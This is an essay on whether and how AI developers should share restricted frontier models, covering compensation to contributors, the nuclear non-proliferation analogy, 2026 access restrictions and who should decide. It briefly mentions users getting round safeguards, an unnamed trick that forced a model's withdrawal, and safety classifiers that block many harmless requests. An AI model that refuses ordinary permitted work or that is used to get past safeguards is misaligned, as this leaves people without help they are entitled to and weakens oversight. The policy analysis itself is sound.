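Releasing a model's weights makes any of these dangers permanent. As Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them. Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers in June because they were using the model through its service. If the customers had downloaded the weights, no government order could have got them back.

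### Which risks apply to which form of sharing

| Form of sharing | Main danger | Can the provider stop it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | None from the model | Yes, but safety gives no reason to |
| Results, such as a medicine | A few results are dangerous in themselves | Not once they are public |
| Supervised use of a hosted model | Users get round the safeguards | Yes |
| Use by vetted groups, with fewer safeguards | A member misuses the model, or someone steals a password | Yes, though perhaps too late |
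| Weights | Anyone can strip out the safeguards | No |

Even a good safety reason for keeping a model closed does not justify refusing to share the money it makes. A developer might object that a levy would leave it less to spend on safety research, but the same is true of its electricity bill, which it is still expected to pay.

A model that isn't on sale brings in no revenue to tax, though its developer may still gain a lot from it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) describes an unreleased "Model 2" that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and for generating data. A levy on the company's whole revenue would capture some of that gain later, when other products use that work.

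Most results produced with AI are safe to share. A regulator can test a medicine designed with AI like any other medicine, and people can take it without access to the model, just as countries can receive vaccine doses without receiving the factory. A list of unrepaired software flaws is an exception, since it would help attackers. The AI developer can give that list to the people who maintain the software, and everyone else can have the repaired version.

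Supervised use has drawbacks for ordinary users. Anthropic runs smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that check requests to Fable 5 and block those that look dangerous. To leave a margin for error, it sets them to block many harmless requests too. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. A programmer repairing her own code may therefore get a refusal, and every customer gives up some privacy. Some users complained in July that the model wouldn't answer basic biology questions. Still, for most people this is far better than having no model.

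Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of vetted organisations that defend important software. Vetting makes it less likely that a user is an attacker, but with fewer safeguards each user can do more harm.

Model weights are the riskiest thing to share, and many contributors would get little from them. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* reports that Africa has 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data centre capacity. Most clinics there would do better with a hosted service in a local language than with the weights. The best reason for a clinic to want the weights is that nobody could then switch the model off.

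This ranking assumes that the danger comes from users. If a developer can't control the model itself, neither supervised use nor use by the developer's own staff is safe. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company that denies the public access on these grounds should explain why its own employees may run the model.

### The hiker and the cabin

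Suppose a contributor has a valid claim to use a model and the developer refuses because of a real danger. The refusal may be right, but the developer could still owe the contributor something. The philosopher Joel Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, gave the standard example of a justified act that leaves a debt. As Frederick (2013) retells it in *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3*, a blizzard catches a hiker in the mountains, and she will die unless she finds shelter. She breaks a window to get into a locked cabin and stays for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. Hardly anyone thinks she should have frozen instead, but most people think she should pay for the damage.

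*Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* (Spafford, 2025) sets out two explanations for why the hiker may break in. On the first, property rights have a built-in exception for emergencies, so the owner has no claim against her during the storm. On the second, he still has a claim, but her life outweighs it. The second better explains why she owes him afterward, because it would be odd to owe him for something he had no right to refuse.

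Both explanations apply to AI. Someone who wants to use Mythos 5 to rob a bank has no claim to do so, however much of her writing went into the training data. But a nurse who wants help with a diagnosis has done nothing to lose her claim if the developer refuses her only because it can't tell her from the robber. The danger outweighs her claim, and she goes without help for the sake of everyone's safety.

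Spafford argues that infringing a claim doesn't by itself create a special duty to compensate. If a computer fault sends your neighbour an email from your account asking him to cut down your tree, and he does, he has infringed your right. But he acted reasonably on the evidence he had, so it seems unfair to make him bear the whole cost. Spafford adds that such a duty conflicts with luck egalitarianism, roughly the view that nobody should be worse off than others through bad luck.

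The objection is a good one for accidents, but a developer that withholds a model, unlike the neighbour, knows what it is refusing and often keeps using the model itself. Even if Spafford is right about who should pay, it doesn't follow that the nurse should bear the loss alone. A luck egalitarian has a reason to spread the loss, since the nurse just happens to need something that other people could misuse.

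Perhaps the developer should not have to pay all of it, because withholding a dangerous model protects everyone, including the nurse, whereas the hiker saved only herself. A closer comparison is a town that pulls down one house to stop a fire from spreading. The owner is safer too, but only she has lost her house, so the whole town should help her rebuild. Similarly, governments could pay part of the cost of restricting AI, and the developer could pay more if it profits from being the only one with the model.

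The strength of a claim to access depends on how much people lose if they are refused. Say a hospital could save 100 hours of work a month by adapting a model's weights to its own language, or 80 hours by using the hosted version. If the developer refuses only the weights, the hospital loses 20 hours a month, and the developer could make up most of that by improving the hosted version in that language. If the hospital gets neither, it loses all 100 hours and has a much stronger claim.

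This applies only to people who had a claim to access itself. If their claim was only to a fair return of some kind, a developer that pays them enough money owes them nothing more for refusing access.

### The nuclear bargain

Governments have traded restraint for help before. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them for the time being. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members able to help are supposed to do so, paying particular attention to developing countries. Article VI commits every member to negotiate towards disarmament.

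Fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because alliances and the cost of the weapons also deterred governments.

The promised help has been useful but modest. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, also helps poorer countries use radiation to treat cancer and control pests. In the 1990s it helped Zanzibar get rid of the tsetse fly, which spreads disease among cattle, by releasing males sterilised by radiation. However, the treaty doesn't say how much help anyone must give, and the agency's programme relies largely on voluntary contributions.

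Members have disagreed most about technology that has both peaceful and military uses. India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed a group to tighten their rules, especially on equipment for enriching uranium. Many developing countries complained that the exporters were taking back part of what Article IV had promised. Iran has long maintained that the article includes a right to enrich. The United States disputes this, and the text doesn't mention enrichment. All five of the original nuclear powers still have their weapons, and in 2008 the exporters made an exception for India, which gave it much of the trade that was supposed to reward countries for joining the treaty.

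A similar bargain for AI would need to state amounts, as the Pandemic Agreement does for vaccines. It would work best by offering hosted services and results, much as the nuclear agency offers cancer treatment without giving anyone enriched uranium. The bargain would be harder for AI because nobody can be sure how many copies of a model's weights exist, whereas inspectors can weigh uranium. Governments also chose to sign the nuclear treaty, but nobody has asked the people refused access to AI models whether they accept the terms.

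### Who could use the strongest models in 2026

Anthropic announced in April that it wouldn't release its Mythos Preview model to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave selected organisations access for defensive work through Project Glasswing. Restrictions on several other models followed.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
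| From April | Mythos Preview | Organisations that Anthropic selected |
| 12 June to 1 July | Fable 5 | No customers |
| From late June | Mythos 5 | US organisations that the government approved |
| 26 June to July | GPT-5.6 | A small group that OpenAI had named to the government |
| August | Model 2 | Anthropic's staff |
| From September | Astra's strongest cyber abilities | Trusted testers at first |

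The June withdrawal followed an order from the US Commerce Department, which had learned of the trick Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the trick in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 was restored only for approved American organisations, and Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners.

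The president's executive order of 2 June described its framework as voluntary. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that the administration approved a broad launch in July. The think tank argues that the government now licenses frontier models in practice.

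European governments and banks were among those left out. In May, euro-area finance ministers pressed Anthropic to let European companies use Mythos and complained that they were judging the risk from rumours (The Star, *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences*, 2026). The White House opposed wider access. The chief supervisor at Germany's central bank urged the EU to raise the matter in Washington, because only a handful of American banks had the model (it-daily, *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic’s Mythos*). Later that month the European Central Bank, which couldn't use Mythos itself, summoned the banks it supervises to discuss the model's risks (ActuIA, *AI & Banks*).

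India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, raised the issue at the G7 summit five days after the June order. In the text on his official website, PMINDIA, he says that no country is secure online unless all are, and that access should be "broad and inclusive". He then requests access for "democratic nations", which would leave out a large share of the people whose writing trained the models.

Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026), by the Indonesian writer Tuhu Nugraha, concerns countries with even less influence. Nugraha argues that much of the developing world gets no early warning, has no chance to test the models, has no say over what counts as too dangerous, and may be harmed first because its institutions are weaker. He asks for warnings, limited testing partnerships and joint exercises for banks, power companies and other vital services,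 but not for the model weights.

### Do defenders need the model itself?

The European complaint is a strong objection to restriction, because the same ability that helps attackers find weaknesses helps defenders fix them. The Edge Singapore quotes Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, saying that "financial stability is global". He warned that an attack on European banks could spread to the United States, so even a government that cared only about Americans would have a reason to help.

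But defenders can benefit without using the model themselves. If an approved American company uses Mythos to find a flaw in widely used software and the maintainers repair it, a bank in Lisbon is safer as soon as it installs the update. Software the bank wrote for itself would still need its own tests, which the EU was discussing with Anthropic in May, according to The Star's *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws* (2026). Giving the bank test results would be much less risky than giving it the model, but the bank would depend on an American company for new tests every time its software changed. Vetted use would be better for large banks and national security agencies that can protect the model properly.

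Nationality is a poor basis for deciding who gets that access, because American criminals are as dangerous as foreign ones and a French hospital's security team is no more dangerous than an American hospital's. The June order would have treated all foreign nationals the same, regardless of why they wanted the models. A government may reasonably worry about foreign spies, but it can check an organisation's ownership and security without excluding everyone abroad.

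### Does restriction only delay the danger?

Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so anything a company withholds today may soon be available to anyone. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported in June on two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. Anthropic said at about the same time that Mythos 5 was ahead of every other model. Both claims may be true if the evaluations left out Mythos 5, which very few people could use.

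David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that restrictions could cause the United States to lose its lead. Use of Chinese open models was rising quickly in the same weeks, though Axios links that mainly to price. These models give people abroad some of the access that American companies refuse them. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees this as a commercial strategy in which China gives away the weights, sells the technology around them and makes other countries dependent on that technology. Even so, a hospital that can run such a model is better off having the choice.

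A delay still helps if people use it. Six months is long enough to fix many of the software flaws a new model can find, provided the maintainers learn about them. If the developer merely withholds the model, the flaws will still be there when an open model catches up. Restricting a model because of cyber risks is therefore easiest to justify when the developer also helps defenders. Delay helps less against biological weapons because nobody can update human bodies the way they update software, although governments could use the time to improve vaccines and disease monitoring. For the most serious biological dangers, restricting only American models wouldn't be enough, and governments would need an agreement that also covers China.

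### Safety as a pretext

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release may also be protecting its profits. Restricting access can keep competitors from studying the model, let the company charge selected customers a high price and impress investors with the technology's power. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when they announced several of these restrictions. But withholding a model also means giving up sales. The June order didn't serve Anthropic's interests, since the company couldn't offer Fable 5 to any customer for nearly three weeks, and it publicly disagreed with the decision.

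In that case, people were more suspicious of the government. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether it was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a disliked company. The Center for American Progress, which opposes the administration, imagines a president secretly giving one party's campaign early access to a new model and refusing the other's. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would be hard to find out if the rules were secret.

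A danger can be real even if the people warning about it have bad motives. A shopkeeper may report a rival's faulty wiring because he wants the rival to close, but the wiring could still start a fire. The motive for a restriction therefore matters less than whether the restriction fits the danger. If weaker models can already do the same dangerous tasks, or if a supervised version would remove most of the risk, a total ban needs some other justification.

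Compensation would also discourage developers from overstating a model's danger. At present, a developer that does so can keep the whole advantage of having the model to itself. It would gain less if it had to pay more money or provide free supervised use or security testing whenever it withheld a model. The compensation would have to be moderate, because a very large amount would tempt companies to release models they ought to withhold.

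Restriction concentrates power even when everyone's motives are good. According to Mills, staff at both companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. A few thousand employees would then have tools that no university, newspaper or foreign government could use or examine. Outside inspection seems a better answer to this problem than public release, because inspectors could check how a company uses the model without making the model available to attackers.

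### Contributors can be victims too

People who ask for access on the contributors' behalf sometimes forget that contributors also bear the risks. A woman in Jakarta who has written hundreds of encyclopedia articles could lose her savings to fraud or die in an epidemic that the model helped someone cause. She has a claim to protection from the model's dangers as well as to a share of its benefits. She might reasonably prefer a supervised service to a release of the weights, which would let her alter the model but would also help anyone who wanted to rob her.

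Everyone has a claim to protection, whether or not they contributed to the training data. A farmer who has never been online is entitled not to have his water supply attacked. Fortune (2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called in September for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, a demand that covers everyone. Contributors have an additional complaint if a developer is careless. A security researcher who published her findings so that others could repair their software has reason to object when a company uses those findings to build a tool for attackers.

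Restricting access to AI can also leave some countries with less protection and benefit than others. Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models* quotes Amitabh Kant, former head of the Indian government's policy think tank, as saying that India supplies nearly 33% of the data that global companies use to refine language models. He fears that companies will sell the improved models back to poor countries at high prices. If companies instead refuse to sell these countries their strongest models, the countries will have helped build something that attackers may eventually use against them, without getting the early benefits or the means to prepare.

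People refused access for safety reasons should therefore get protection first, including prompt warnings, free repairs and tests of vital systems. They also need a substitute for the benefits they miss. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* describes one proposal for this, a public infrastructure scheme modelled on India's digital payment system. It would give countries models that need little computing power and datasets in many languages, which they could adapt for health, farming and education. Such models would be much less dangerous than the frontier models the companies hold back, and they would be good enough for many everyday tasks.

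### Who should decide?

A developer knows its model best, but it shouldn't have the final say on access because it profits from the decision. A government can take a wider view and has experts on weapons and cyberattacks. The United States has left the decision to officials without giving them clear rules. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export law behind the June order a "strained fit" for a model that people use over the internet. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* notes that the executive order of 2 June tells security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. By October the government still hadn't published the resulting framework. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

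There is wide agreement that a law would be better. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a power for Congress to overrule them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, adds that any licensing of weights should include the protections American law gives to speech, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The government would then have to decide quickly and bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

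Under such a law, officials would first have to identify the danger and the form of access that creates it. They would then compare the model with those that attackers can already get, and ask whether a supervised version would be safe enough. The restriction would expire after a few months unless they renewed it. They would publish their reasons, leaving out details that could help an attacker. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order against Fable 5 would probably have failed the comparison with available models. A decision to keep the weights of Mythos 5 secret would have easily met the law's requirements.

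Even a good American law would leave most contributors without a say, because they don't vote in the United States and can't easily sue there. An international body could hear from them, but governments took decades to build the one that inspects nuclear plants, and companies release new models every few months. In the meantime, Congress could let a hospital in Nairobi or a bank in Madrid apply for vetted use on the same terms as American institutions, and require officials to give reasons if they refuse.
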